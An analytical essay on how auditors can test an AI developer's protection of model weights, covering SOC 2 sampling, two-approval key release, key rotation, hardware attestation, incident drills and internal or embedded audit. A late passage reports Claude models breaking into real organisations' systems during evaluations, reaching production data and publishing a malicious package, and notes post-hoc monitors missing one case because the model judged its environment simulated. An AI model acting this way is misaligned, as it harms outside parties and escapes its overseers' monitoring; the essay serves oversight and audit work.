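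The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3402* (2022), an edition of the international standard for reports on controls that affect customers' accounts, gives the same reason. It does not bind SOC 2 auditors, but its reasoning also applies to their work. Checking a manual control once provides no evidence about how it operated at other times. For an automated control, checking its design and that the organisation put it into use may be enough evidence that it operated effectively, depending on the auditor's tests of other controls, such as those over program changes.

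Suppose an administrator switched the rule off for ten days in a 12-month period. An auditor who tests the rule on one random day has a 97% chance of finding it on. The auditor needs a record of changes to the rule to cover the other 364 days.

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for financial audits, goes further and lets auditors rely on a test from an earlier year. They must confirm that the control has not changed since, and keep testing the controls over program changes, access and computer operations. The method suits purchased software that the customer cannot modify, but an AI developer's own systems are unlikely to fit that description. A SOC 2 auditor also has little reason to use it, because repeating one test takes little work and the opinion needs evidence from the current period.

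### A key that needs two approvals

At the invented developer, a second employee approves each privileged access to the weights. Suppose the developer now uses software to enforce a stricter rule. It encrypts the weights and controls the decryption key through a key service, which protects keys and logs their use. When an engineer requests access, two other employees must approve the request from their own accounts. The key service releases the key only after checking that the approvals came from two different people, neither of them the requester. The Frontier Model Forum's *Foundational Security Practices* calls this kind of arrangement "quorum-based access", a guard against both malice and carelessness.

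Servers load the weights millions of times a year, too often for anyone to approve each load, so the key service also has a list of approved servers that get the key automatically.

The auditor first checks the service's settings for how many approvals it requires, who may give them, how long they last, and whether there is an emergency exception. The auditor then examines how the service handles requests. One of the nine real accesses can serve as the allowed request, but it proves little alone, because a service that gave the key to anyone who asked would also have released it nine times. The auditor therefore also needs to see the service refuse requests, such as one with only one approval, one approved by the engineer who made it, and one from a server that is not on the list. The developer can stage these requests with a dummy file under the same rule, so that no weights are exposed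 if the service wrongly grants one.

Then the auditor reviews every change during the period to the service's software, settings and lists, which are easy to overlook. The PCAOB describes a program that calculates interest correctly but depends on a table of rates. At the developer, an engineer who can add a second personal account to the approver list, or a laptop to the server list, can get the key without breaking the rule. The PCAOB also warns about controls that depend on an assumption that may stop being true. The two-approval rule assumes that each account belongs to one person, so a shared account for the on-call team would defeat it.

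Finally, the auditor checks whether administrators can bypass the rule. If an administrator could lower the requirement from two approvals to one, take the key and restore the setting, the configuration would still look correct when the auditor inspected it. Both changes should appear in the change log, provided the log is complete and that administrator cannot edit it. A better design also requires two approvals for any change to the rule. Backup copies of the key need the same protection, because anyone who can restore one alone can get the key without using the key service.

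GAO's *Federal Information System Controls Audit Manual* (2026), written for audits of US government information systems, calls this relationship a control dependency. Under the manual, auditors test a configurable control together with the access and change controls that protect it. They may test those supporting controls first and, if they fail, skip testing the configurable control. That order makes sense for weights because there is little point in testing the two-approval rule with sample requests if one administrator can export the key alone.

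Two parts of the audit still require testing more than one item. Software can require two approvals, but it cannot make the approvers read the request. People carried out that review nine times, and the auditor should examine all nine. The auditor should also check every place where the developer has installed the rule. At minware, CBIZ inspected the encryption settings on a sample of workstations, databases and storage systems. If an AI developer keeps weights in five stores, correct settings on the first are weak evidence that the fifth is set correctly.

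### Which key a rotation replaces

An engineer who has received the key could keep a copy, which is one reason to rotate keys. But "rotation" can refer to two different jobs.

Developers encrypt a large file, such as a set of weights, with a *data key*. They commonly then encrypt, or *wrap*, the data key with a second key, here called the *protecting key*, which stays inside the key service. The wrapped data key can be stored next to the file because it is useless until the key service unwraps it. In the two-approval system, the service releases the unwrapped data key.

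To replace the data key, the developer has to decrypt every copy of the weights and encrypt it again under a new key, which is slow for files of several terabytes. The job reads the weights in decrypted form, so it should appear in the storage log. If a person runs the job, it also counts as privileged access to the weights and needs approval.

Replacing the protecting key is much quicker because it changes only a tiny amount of data. The service unwraps the data key and wraps it again under the new protecting key, leaving the data key itself and the encrypted weights unchanged.

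Automatic rotation in a cloud key service may do even less. The service may create a new version of the protecting key for future use and keep the old one to unwrap existing data keys. A developer could then truthfully report four rotations in a year while every data key remained wrapped under a two-year-old version.

The hypothetical developer's control covers "the key that encrypts the weights" and requires the team to retire the old one. Read literally, that is the data key, so rewrapping it without replacing it would be a deviation. If the developer meant the key that protects the data key, it should change the wording before the audit period starts.

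### Evidence for each step

Each step of a rotation leaves different evidence:

| Step | New data key | New protecting key |
|---|---|---|
| Create the new key | Key-service log entry with the time, the key's identifier and who or what created it | The same |
| Re-encrypt or rewrap | Job record for every copy of the weights, with the new key's identifier attached to each file | The new version's identifier on every wrapped data key |
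| Switch services | Servers load the re-encrypted files, and requests for the old key stop | Servers' requests use the new version, and requests for the old version stop |
| Retire the old key | Records that the team destroyed the old key and old encrypted files, and a failed attempt to obtain the key | Record that the service disabled or destroyed the old version, and a refused attempt to use it |

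The log entry for a new key is the easiest evidence to get and the least informative, because a new key protects nothing until the developer uses it. The auditor should also check that the two-approval rule applies to the new key, because a team could carry out every other step correctly and still leave the key open to any administrator.

For the second step, the auditor compares the files with the inventory of copies. If the developer holds 30 copies and the job re-encrypted 28, two still depend on the old key. Those two may well be backups, and the last step, destroying the old key, would make them unreadable. A team worried about losing a backup may leave the old key active indefinitely.

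A careful team might disable the old key for 30 days to see whether anything breaks before destroying it. If the audit covers a calendar year and the last of four rotations takes place in mid-December, the team will not destroy the old key until January. The auditor can confirm that the first three rotations were complete and that the fourth was on schedule, but not that the team destroyed the last old key.

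Testing all four rotations is reasonable even though the sampling tables suggest two. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3402 gives quarterly controls as an example of when to examine every item, and GAO says auditors may find this necessary for controls that run once or twice a year. With 30 copies, four rotations produce 120 re-encrypted files, and software can check each file's key identifier against the expected one.

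### What rotation cannot undo

Anyone who has the weights in decrypted form can run them without a key. Replacing either key, however promptly, has no effect on that copy. What rotation can do depends on what the thief holds:

| The thief holds | Replacing the data key | Replacing the protecting key |
|---|---|---|
| An encrypted copy only | Helps if the developer destroys every copy of the old data key | Does not help if the thief later obtains the data key |
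| The data key only | Helps once the developer has re-encrypted the files and deleted the old versions | Does not help |
| The protecting key only | Does not help if the same protecting key wraps the new data key | Helps if the developer rewraps every data key and deletes the old wrapped copies |
| An encrypted copy and its data key | Does not help | Does not help |
| Decrypted weights | Does not help | Does not help |

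Rotation therefore helps most when a thief has only part of what they need, and even then it may come too late. Someone who steals the data key at a random moment has, on average, six or seven weeks before the next quarterly rotation. Copying a two-terabyte file takes about 19 days even over a slow connection of 10 megabits a second. A perfect record of four rotations is evidence that the developer limits the life of its keys, but the auditor should not treat it as evidence that nobody took the weights.

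### minware's test

minware's report shows how a real auditor tests rotation. The control covers SSH keys, which staff use to log in to servers remotely. It requires minware to store the keys securely, rotate them and revoke any that are compromised. CBIZ inspected the rotation policy, the rotation settings and one recently completed rotation, and noted no exceptions.

This is close to the standard test of an automated control, and minware uses an Amazon tool to manage and rotate keys. CBIZ also inspected the list of people with administrator access to minware's cloud account and tested samples of system changes, which are the right supporting tests. CBIZ does not state whether any sampled change affected the rotation settings. It also does not give the required frequency or the number of rotations in the 12 months, so a reader cannot tell whether the rotation it inspected was the only one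 or one of dozens.

Revocation of compromised keys is harder to assess because CBIZ found no security incidents in the period, and a compromised key would presumably have been one. That part of the control was probably never used, yet "No exceptions noted" covers the whole control. Splitting the control in two would have let CBIZ report that rotation worked and that revocation did not operate during the period.

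The test would also need more steps for a key that encrypts weights. An SSH key grants access to a system, so replacing it means installing the new key and removing the old one, without re-encrypting any files. An auditor who used CBIZ's three inspections on a weight-encryption key could see a new key and miss that the weights were still encrypted with the old one.

### An annual rotation in a three-month audit

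Suppose a developer rotates its key once a year and chooses an audit period from 1 April to 30 June 2026. The records show no rotation in that period. If the last rotation was on 1 February 2026, the next is not due until February 2027, and the auditor should report that the control did not operate. If it was on 1 May 2025, the team missed the rotation due on 1 May 2026, which is a deviation. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to look up the date of the last rotation before the period.

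The auditor can read the record of the February rotation, but that record is not evidence of how the control operated between April and June. The simplest remedy is a longer period. The Malaysian Institute of Accountants' edition of ISAE 3402 says a Type 2 report ordinarily covers at least six months. An annual rotation on an arbitrary date would have an even chance of falling within a six-month period, while a 12-month period should always include one.

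The developer could also restate the control as a requirement that no key in use be more than 12 months old. The auditor can test that on any day, even if no rotation took place during the period. A key created on 1 February was five months old on 30 June, and the key-service log can show that servers used it throughout the period. The test still provides no evidence from the period that the team can re-encrypt the weights and retire a key without leaving copies behind.

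### Attestation by hardware

The two-approval rule controls who gets the key, but whoever runs the machine that receives it may be able to read the key or the weights from the machine's memory. This is a particular problem when another company owns the hardware, and a SOC 2 report often excludes such hardware.

Confidential computing uses chips designed to isolate a program from the machine's operator. Through *attestation*, the chip signs a statement identifying the software it is running, and a key broker checks the statement before releasing the key. In conference slides, DigiCert, which sells digital certificates, points out that someone who was never at the machine can check this statement. That would be useful to an auditor who never visits the data centre. DigiCert assigns itself the role of checking the statement, so it has a commercial interest in the idea.

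In September 2026 the confidential computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard for weights that leave the developer's servers. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes how it works. The program that needs the weights requests a single-use challenge from a broker. The processor and, where required, the graphics chip return signed evidence linking the challenge, a measurement of the running program and a temporary key for that launch. The broker checks the signatures, the certificates behind them and their revocation status, and whether the evidence is fresh. If everything matches, it sends the decryption key, encrypted so that only that program can open it; otherwise it sends no key.

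The measurement is the most useful part for an auditor. The PCAOB suggests using programs' compilation dates as evidence that nobody changed them. A measurement is much stronger evidence, because altered software produces a different one, which the broker rejects. But anyone who can add to the broker's list of accepted measurements without a second person's approval can approve a program that copies the weights. The auditor must therefore review changes to that list, as with the list of approved servers.

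The public demonstration runs the broker and the program together in one ordinary process, with synthetic evidence and a placeholder key. All 91 checks in the accompanying test suite pass, but they use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic verification of graphics chips. A developer that gave its auditor these results would show only that the reference code follows its own logic, which is evidence about design.

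OPAQUE says it also ran the exchange on an Nvidia H100 and on separate AMD and Intel servers. These runs are better evidence that the standard can work, but they do not cover any particular developer's machines. The auditor would want to see the deployed system release a key to the approved program but not to a modified one, on the hardware that holds the weights.

Even then, as Pogorelec reports, a valid signature does not show whether the key was authorised or an attacker extracted it from the chip, and researchers have documented physical attacks on such chips. Attestation is therefore weakest against someone with physical access and expert help. It seems more useful against an ordinary administrator at a cloud provider, who would otherwise need only a password.

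### Has the uncertainty only moved?

The main objection to testing the mechanism is that the auditor no longer has to judge a process from nine approvals but must instead trust the people who change the software and administer the key service. A wrong setting is also worse than a forgotten approval, because it exposes every access, not just one, until someone corrects it.

System changes and administrator activity produce far more events to test. Suppose the developer makes 400 system changes a year through the same review process. If the auditor samples 60 and finds no failures, the 95% upper limit on that process's failure rate is about 5%, compared with 28% for nine approvals with no failures.

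This is right about the process as a whole, but few of the changes may be able to affect the weights. If 12 of the 400 involve the key service, a random sample of 25 has a 46% chance of including none of them. The auditor should test all 12 and sample from the rest. Emergency changes need particular care. minware puts them through the standard process retroactively, which is sensible for fixing a broken website, but at an AI developer it could let an engineer change the release rule and take the key before anyone reviews the change.

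Twelve clean changes would leave an upper limit of 22% on the failure rate of the review process, so they are not much better than nine approvals for forecasting, though they are much better evidence about the past year. If the auditor has seen the rule work, examined every change to it and confirmed that nobody could bypass it, then it was in force for every request, including any meant to go unnoticed. Nine clean approval tickets provide no evidence about such hidden requests. A year with no changes to the key service would be better still, because an empty change log, if it is complete, is direct evidence that the rule stayed the same.

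Administrator access is harder to verify this way. Routine logins are common, but the emergency account that can override the rule may go unused for years. The auditor can confirm that nobody logged in to it, that no one person holds its whole password, and that any login would set off an alert outside the administrators' control. The auditor cannot tell from the settings whether anyone would respond to that alert.

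## Drills and staged events as evidence of incident response

The most direct way to learn whether anyone would respond to an alert is to set one off. Doing so can provide useful evidence for the three SOC 2 criteria on incidents, CC7.3 to CC7.5. CC7.3 calls for an organisation to decide whether security events "could or have resulted in a failure" to meet its objectives. Events that meet this test are security incidents. The response CC7.4 calls for includes understanding, containing, remediating and communicating them.

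In a year without incidents, a drill may be the only evidence of the response plan in use. The text of the criteria does not mention drills, but Kirkpatrick (2019), explaining CC7.4 in *SOC 2 Academy*, stresses the importance of testing the plan. Discourse, which hosts online forums, lists an annual test as a control in its SOC 2 report for June 2025 to May 2026, and minware's SOC 2 report also lists one.

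### What each kind of test exercises

| Evidence | What it exercises | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the plan | Whether the steps make sense and name the right people | Whether anyone can carry them out |
| Tabletop discussion | Whether staff know their roles and can agree on decisions | Alerts, permissions, tools and speed |
| Announced technical drill | Whether staff can revoke access and block transfers on real systems | Whether anyone would notice an attack without warning |
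| Unannounced exercise | Detection, and the response of whoever is on duty | Attacks unlike the staged one |
| Review of minor real incidents | Real alerts, decisions and records during normal work | Steps that only a theft of weights would require |

In a tabletop exercise, people talk through what they would do. Skryabina, Betts and colleagues (2020), in *The role of emergency preparedness exercises*, describe these discussions as low-pressure and usually not in real time, and note that practice under realistic pressure has exposed errors that discussions missed. In a tabletop exercise, an engineer can say "I would revoke the session" without discovering that the on-call account lacks permission to do it.

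Tabletop exercises are still useful for people who never touch the systems. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (Borchers et al., 2026) describes them as much more lightweight than technical exercises on simulated networks, and as relevant to less technical roles such as IT management. Lawyers and executives would have to decide whom to tell about stolen weights, and they can practise that decision in a tabletop exercise.

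Only an unannounced exercise tests detection from the beginning. Hospitals hold "mock codes", simulated cardiac arrests on a working ward, without telling staff when they will happen. According to *Assessment of the Quality of Pediatric Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation*, the surprise causes difficulties and emotions similar to those of a real arrest.

Evidence from aviation also supports including surprise in drills. According to *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), pilots in several fatal crashes did not use skills they had learned in training. Simulator research has found that pilots who train on unpredictable, varied scenarios cope better with unexpected situations. Landman, Groen and colleagues note in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots* that newer safety rules recommend including surprise in training for loss of control.

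Minor real incidents are the most realistic evidence, but they may have little in common with a theft of weights. In its audit of Discourse, Schellman inspected tickets for a sample of security incidents and postmortems for a sample of high-risk ones, and noted no exceptions. This is good evidence that staff recorded incidents and followed them up. Schellman does not report how many incidents there were or how long the responses took, so a reader cannot tell whether the team responded quickly.

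### Whether the drill took place and whether the response would work

CBIZ "inspected the incident response tabletop exercise" for minware's annual test and noted no exceptions. The entry in minware's report doesn't give the scenario, participants or outcome.

As written, the control requires only that a test take place. If minware's staff had been unable to find the plan during the exercise, the control would still have operated and CBIZ could still have noted no exceptions. In its entry for Discourse, Schellman similarly concludes that the company tested its plan during the period, but does not give the type of test or the result. Both reports are useful evidence that a test took place, but not that the response would work.

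To support that second claim, a drill must run on the systems that staff would use in a real incident, give the people on duty no warning, and have pass marks set in advance. Without pass marks, the organisers can call almost any exercise a success afterwards.

A developer could write these conditions into the control, for example by requiring an unannounced drill every quarter, with set time limits, and a repeat within 30 days if the team misses any of them. The auditor would then have results to test. A failed drill followed by repairs and a repeat should not count as a deviation, because that would give the developer a reason to stage easy drills. A single pass is weak evidence by itself, since a team that often fails could still pass once.

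### How well exercises predict real performance

The evidence on drills is thin, and little of it comes from cybersecurity. *Research and Practice of Delivering Tabletop Exercises* (Vykopal, Čeleda and colleagues, 2024) surveyed the academic literature and found that most exercises did not systematically collect data on what trainees learned. Newer software makes such data easier to collect. *Technology-Enhanced Tabletop Exercises for Cybersecurity Education* (Vykopal, Čeleda and Horák, 2026) describes its use in 25 exercises with 743 participants. These were university courses and extracurricular events, so they cannot show how the participants would handle a real attack.

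The closest test is *Association between cardiopulmonary resuscitation audit results with in-situ simulation* (Ruangsomboon, Surabenjawongse and colleagues, 2023), which compared drill scores with the outcomes of real cardiac arrests at a Bangkok hospital. On random dates within an announced period, assessors brought a mannequin to each unit, staged an arrest without further warning and scored the team from 0 to 10. The 483 real arrests occurred in 61 units before the 2015 drills.

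Each extra point on the drill was associated with 32% higher odds of restoring a patient's circulation (95% confidence interval 4% to 67%). For a unit with the average success rate of 65%, an increase of that size would raise the rate to about 71%. Units with higher scores also defibrillated patients sooner, although this result comes from only 55 patients. The association between drill scores and survival to discharge was not statistically significant.

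This is encouraging, but the cardiac arrests came before the drills, so the study shows only that scores agreed with past performance. The staff in a drill may not have been the ones who treated the patients, and all the drills took place during office hours. Average scores fell from 7.3 in 2013 to 5.8 in 2019 while the rate of restored circulation did not change, which makes it doubtful that a score means the same thing from year to year.

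A second study concerns the Manchester Arena bombing of May 2017, which killed 22 people. Two months earlier, local health services had held a tabletop exercise and a live exercise on mass casualties. Skryabina and colleagues surveyed 86 people who had responded to attacks that year, 79 of them in Manchester. The 36 who had taken part in an exercise felt better prepared by their training than the 50 who had not. But the two groups rated their own performance almost the same, averaging 4.06 and 3.94.

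When asked directly, 24 of the 28 people who had attended the live exercise said it had improved their ability to respond. Only five of the 13 who had attended the tabletop exercise said the same of it, and three of those five had also attended the live exercise. Skryabina and colleagues call their findings strong objective evidence that exercises improved the response, which seems too strong because the study relies on responders' own accounts. One interviewee's specific example is more persuasive. The interviewee described a problem with blood supply that the exercise had exposed and that staff had solved before the bombing.

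Other medical studies test whether drills improve performance, rather than whether drill scores predict it. *Improved Code Team Performance and Outcomes* describes a children's cardiac unit where staff gave epinephrine faster in both drills and real arrests after mock codes began. It also reports that earlier research had mixed results. *The Impact of Mock Code Simulation on the Resuscitation Practice* compares only 13 patients before a mock code programme with 19 after it. In both studies, other changes at the hospital could explain some of the improvement. Ismail and Kattan (2026), in *Evaluation of the Effect of Mock Code Simulations on Code Blue Outcomes*, still call evidence from comparable Saudi hospitals scarce.

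A good score in a realistic, unannounced drill is therefore modest evidence that an organization would respond well to a real incident, and completing a tabletop exercise is weaker evidence. AI developers will probably never be able to repeat the Bangkok comparison for thefts of weights, because it required hundreds of real emergencies.

### A drill for suspected copying of weights

The invented developer could run the following drill every quarter. The auditor picks a random date and time, which may fall at night or on a weekend. A tester outside the response team then uses an engineer's account to copy a two-terabyte dummy file to an outside server that the developer controls. The file contains random numbers but has the same labels, access rules and monitoring as real weights. Only the tester, the auditor and one senior manager know about the drill.

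Suppose the network limits outgoing transfers to one gigabit a second. The full copy would take about four and a half hours. These are possible pass marks, all measured from the moment copying starts:

| Step | Time limit | What counts as a pass | Share of file copied by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | 30 minutes | A person opens the alert and treats it as a possible theft | 11% |
| Revoke access | 45 minutes | The tester tries to open another file and fails | 17% |
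| Contain | 90 minutes | The transfer has stopped, and staff have listed everything the account read | 34% |
| Notify | 4 hours | Executives and lawyers know, and have drafts of any notices to outsiders | – |

Revoking access and containing the theft should be scored separately because disabling an account may not stop a transfer already running. The tester should intercept any notices to outsiders so that the drill does not alarm customers or regulators.

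The time limits are illustrative and do not come from a standard. They should depend on how fast a thief could copy the weights. At ten gigabits a second, a thief could copy the whole file in 27 minutes, before the time limit for detection. The developer would then have to detect the copying sooner or slow the transfers.

The most important choice in designing a drill is to start timing when someone starts copying the weights. A drill that begins with a phone call reporting a theft would leave out the time before discovery. When contractors gained access to Mythos Preview, that time was about two weeks.

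Even this drill doesn't test for a thief who copies the file slowly enough to avoid setting off an alert, or one who belongs to the response team. The developer should therefore vary the scenario, for example with a slow copy one quarter and a stolen administrator account the next.

### How often to repeat the drill

Engineers have a similar problem with standby safety equipment, such as emergency shutdown valves. A valve can jam unnoticed because nobody uses it in normal operation. Engineers look for such faults with *proof tests*, in which they deliberately operate the equipment.

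Suppose faults appear at a steady rate of λ a year, and every test finds any fault, which staff repair immediately. The chance that the equipment is broken *t* years after a test is about λ*t*, if λ*t* is small. If tests are *T* years apart, this chance rises from zero just after one test to about λ*T* just before the next, so the average unavailability is about λ*T*/2.

If the equipment fails once every five years on average, it is unavailable about 10% of the time with annual tests, 2.5% with quarterly tests, and about 0.2% with weekly tests.

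The formula suits the technical parts of incident response. An alert may still go to someone who has left the company, or a software update may have broken the script that revokes access. The developer can test alerts and scripts like these automatically every week, without waiting for a full drill.

It suits human teams less well. Each drill covers only one scenario, so it leaves some weaknesses hidden. If quarterly drills could reveal only half of the faults, and nothing had tested for the other half in five years, average unavailability over that period would be about 22%, not 2.5%.

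A problem found in a drill is also less certain to be fixed than a jammed valve, which an engineer can replace. Skryabina and colleagues point out that health services identify the same lessons repeatedly in exercises and real emergencies, which suggests that they often fail to fix the problem. In Bangkok, the units that failed a drill did not improve afterwards, although the analysis included only 16 patients in five such units.

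The failure rate also varies. People learn from drills and forget between them, and staff leave. One Manchester responder was unsure whether the exercise would have helped as much if the bombing had come six months after it. The night shift may also be much weaker than the day shift, and an insider may know when the next drill is due. The 2.5% figure therefore works best as an estimate for equipment and as a reason to prefer quarterly drills to annual ones.

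### What counts as an incident

When an auditor relies on real incidents instead, the organisation's definition of an incident determines which events are in the population. Discourse, for example, sorts incidents by severity. High-severity incidents put the system in a critical state, impair it for longer than customers' contracts allow or expose customer data. Medium-severity incidents may slow the service for a small group of customers. Low-severity incidents do not start the incident response process, so rating an event as low also removes it from the evidence about that process.

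These definitions are reasonable for a forum host, but an AI developer should not copy them. After a theft of weights, the developer's service would keep running at full speed, and the thief might not have touched any customer data. Staff who applied Discourse's definitions literally could rate the theft as minor. A developer that wants its SOC 2 report to cover weights should list unauthorised copying of weights as a high-severity incident.

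Anthropic's 2026 disclosures are harder to classify. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. Each model had to find a secret hidden on another machine. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in the environment of Irregular, a testing partner, gave them access. One model reached a database with several hundred rows of production data. Another published a malicious software package, and 15 real systems ran it.

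Anthropic responded quickly once it started looking. It began a review of 141,006 test runs on 23 July, paused its cyber evaluations the same day, identified the three incidents by the next day and sent notifications on 27 July. But the earliest of the three dated from April, and the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything. In August, Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, in transcripts that its first search had missed. Detection took about three months for the April incident and seven for the January one.

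Until then, Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The first three incidents involved six runs. A random 10% sample of the 141,006 runs would have had a 53% chance of missing all six.

In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, but in September it concluded that the models had also reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. CC7.4 includes understanding an incident, so an auditor who checked only how quickly the first investigation finished would have missed an important part of the response.

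The September assessment also used the incidents to test detection. Anthropic found that its new real-time monitors reliably caught the behaviour. Separate monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because the model's reasoning led them to classify its surroundings as simulated. A developer can repeat this kind of test whenever it changes its monitors, without waiting for another incident.

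Whether the four incidents belong on a SOC 2 incident list depends first on the system boundary. Anthropic says the evaluations ran on dedicated infrastructure without access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. A developer whose system description covers only the service that answers customers' requests could leave such incidents off the list without misstating anything. If the description includes the systems used to test models, omitting the incidents would be hard to justify.

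Whether an event counts as an incident also depends on the developer's commitments, because CC7.3 defines an incident by its effect on the organisation's objectives. In a SOC 2 report, these objectives come from commitments to customers and requirements for the system. The incidents would breach a promise to isolate test environments from the internet, but not a promise to protect customer data. Even if the developer left the incidents off the list, an auditor could ask about the testing partner under CC9.2, which covers risks from vendors and business partners.

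Unauthorised use of a restricted model, such as the contractors' access to Mythos Preview, is easier to classify. It breaches any promise the developer has made to limit who can use the model, even if it happens through systems outside the boundary.

An incident list can't include incidents that nobody has found, however broadly "incident" is defined. Suppose a developer with the same history had an audit period ending on 30 June 2026, and its auditor signed the report in mid-July. Its list would have contained none of the four incidents, because nobody had found them yet.

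## Reviewing each event as it happens

Anthropic would probably have found the January incident months earlier if it had reviewed each test run soon after the run finished, though with more than 140,000 runs, software would have had to do most of the reviewing. Privileged weight access is rare enough for a person to review every instance. It happened nine times in a year at the invented developer, so if each review took half a day, an independent reviewer would need less than a week a year.

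### How the evidence changes

Like log reconciliation, the review would start from the storage system, with an automatic alert whenever a person reads the weights. Neither the people whose access it reports nor AI agents must be able to tamper with the alert. METR's *Updates* page summarises an October 2026 argument that monitoring tools need the same protection as critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up misbehaviour.

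Within two working days of an access, for example, the reviewer asks the engineer and the approver separately what it was for and compares their answers with the logs. The reviewer also checks that the engineer's temporary permission has expired and looks for copies of the weights left on the machine that received them. An auditor who examines a February access the following January has a much harder job, because the engineer may have forgotten the details or left the company, the storage system may have deleted its logs, and someone may have wiped the machine.

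Fresh evidence should also make a disguised deviation easier to recognise. If it raised the chance of recognising one from the 50% assumed earlier to 80%, which is a guess, a reviewer who looked at all nine accesses would miss one such deviation in five instead of one in two.

Reviewing each access promptly also limits how many times a failure repeats. Suppose a software update breaks the approval step after the second of nine accesses, and none of the remaining seven gets real approval. An auditor who tests all nine at the end of the year finds seven deviations. If a reviewer spots the fault at the first of those seven and gets it fixed before the next, there is only one deviation. If the reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting it each time, there are about two on average.

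Reviewing each access as it happens works only if the review finishes before the next access. If all seven accesses happen in one week of a data centre move, several will be over before the first review is finished. The developer could hold each new access until the reviewer has cleared the last one, with an exception for emergencies, but approval is most likely to fail in an emergency.

A review two days after a theft cannot recover the weights, but it can lead the developer to revoke the thief's access, preserve evidence and perhaps confront an employee who has not yet left. To prevent the theft, the reviewer would have to examine the request before the system releases the weights. The reviewer would then be a third approver, and someone else would have to judge whether the approvals worked.

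The developer can list the after-the-fact review as a control in its SOC 2 description. The service auditor would then have nine review records to inspect, and should redo some of the reviews from the original logs, since a reviewer can write "no concerns" without checking them. Nine clean reviews leave the same 28% upper limit on the failure rate as nine clean approvals, but they give the auditor more confidence that the nine events really were clean.

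### Internal auditors

The developer's own internal auditors could do the reviews. Internal auditors check an organisation's controls and report to its board, so that the managers they examine do not control their findings. Banks and listed companies routinely have them. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) considers how internal audit might work at an AI developer.

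They divide the work into audits of models, of the systems around them and of governance. Weight protection falls under systems, along with logging and incident response. They point out that testing a model's behaviour doesn't protect its weights from theft. People with ordinary IT and security audit skills can do much of the work in a system audit, and it usually doesn't delay a model's release.

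Gomez and colleagues list four options for audit frequency: annual audits, quarterly or half-yearly audits, ad hoc reviews, and continuous auditing. Reviewing each access to the weights would be a series of small ad hoc reviews. The board approves the audit plan in advance, but on-demand access can't be scheduled, so the plan would need a standing rule that every privileged access triggers a review.

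More frequent audits put a burden on staff, and giving auditors technical information improves their work but creates a security risk. An in-house team reduces that risk but is less independent. With only nine events a year, the burden on staff is small, and the trade-offs over information access and independence matter more. For model weights, the best arrangement seems to be an internal chief audit executive who brings in outside specialists. Internal staff could handle the raw logs, and an outside specialist could repeat some of the reviews.

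The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI creates some regulatory pressure in this direction by requiring signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about how they manage systemic risks. Signatories can choose who provides that assurance. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that assurance at frontier developers covered company-wide controls or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks. Their paper analyses designs and includes no results from an audit of weight access, and no developer has published any. Internal auditors report to the board, so outsiders might never see such results.

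### Continuous external audit

An outside audit could run continuously instead of ending with a yearly report. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit of a developer deserves. Theft of models is among the risks they want auditors to cover. At each level, the auditor gets more access and takes less on trust:

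| Level | Duration | Evidence that could bear on weight access | What the auditor still takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Written statements, selected documents, interviews with key staff | Much of what the company says |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer | Records of decisions, past incidents, interviews across departments | That nobody is deliberately deceiving the auditor |
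| AAL-3, high | Several years | Any system or decision, relevant internal messages, continuous monitoring | Presumably the hardware, which auditors verify only at AAL-4 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent audit teams | Presumably that the verification tools work, though testers attack those too |

Brundage and colleagues focus mainly on deception by the company. Insider theft is a different problem, because an honest company can pass on a record that an employee has falsified. An auditor at AAL-1 who relies on the company's statements would unknowingly repeat the false information. At AAL-4, rewards for whistleblowers who report theft might expose two colluding employees even if their paperwork was perfect.

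AAL-3 is the lowest level at which auditors review major decisions as they happen, such as training runs, deployments and safety exceptions. The proposal also calls for extra reviews after events such as new releases and serious incidents. An emergency bypass of the two-approval rule might count as a safety exception, but a routine approved copy of the weights would probably not trigger a review. An AAL-3 auditor may examine any area of concern, so the auditor could choose to review weight access as well.

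Most of the levels have not yet been put into practice. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 if significant investment began soon. Audits at these levels have produced no public results on weight access either.

A developer can have someone review nine accesses without waiting for AAL-3, because much of what makes that level difficult, such as cryptographic records of computing use, has little to do with reviewing them. But such a narrow review may give false comfort. Brundage and colleagues warn about companies that protect their public interface well but leave weight storage exposed. A careful review of access to the main weight store could similarly distract from a forgotten copy elsewhere.

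### Resident assessors

Some outside assessors now work inside AI developers. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six-person team uses company equipment in Anthropic's offices and has access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic compares the METR team to bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise.

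OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on 16 November, with agreements covering four organisations. The announced work at the two companies includes:

| Assessor | Developer | Announced work |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Testing models and their safeguards, and assessing alignment |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models try to subvert oversight, and whether anyone would detect it |
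| Goodfire | OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training by analysing models' internal workings |
| METR | OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in one large training run, and a test of monitoring |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment evaluations |

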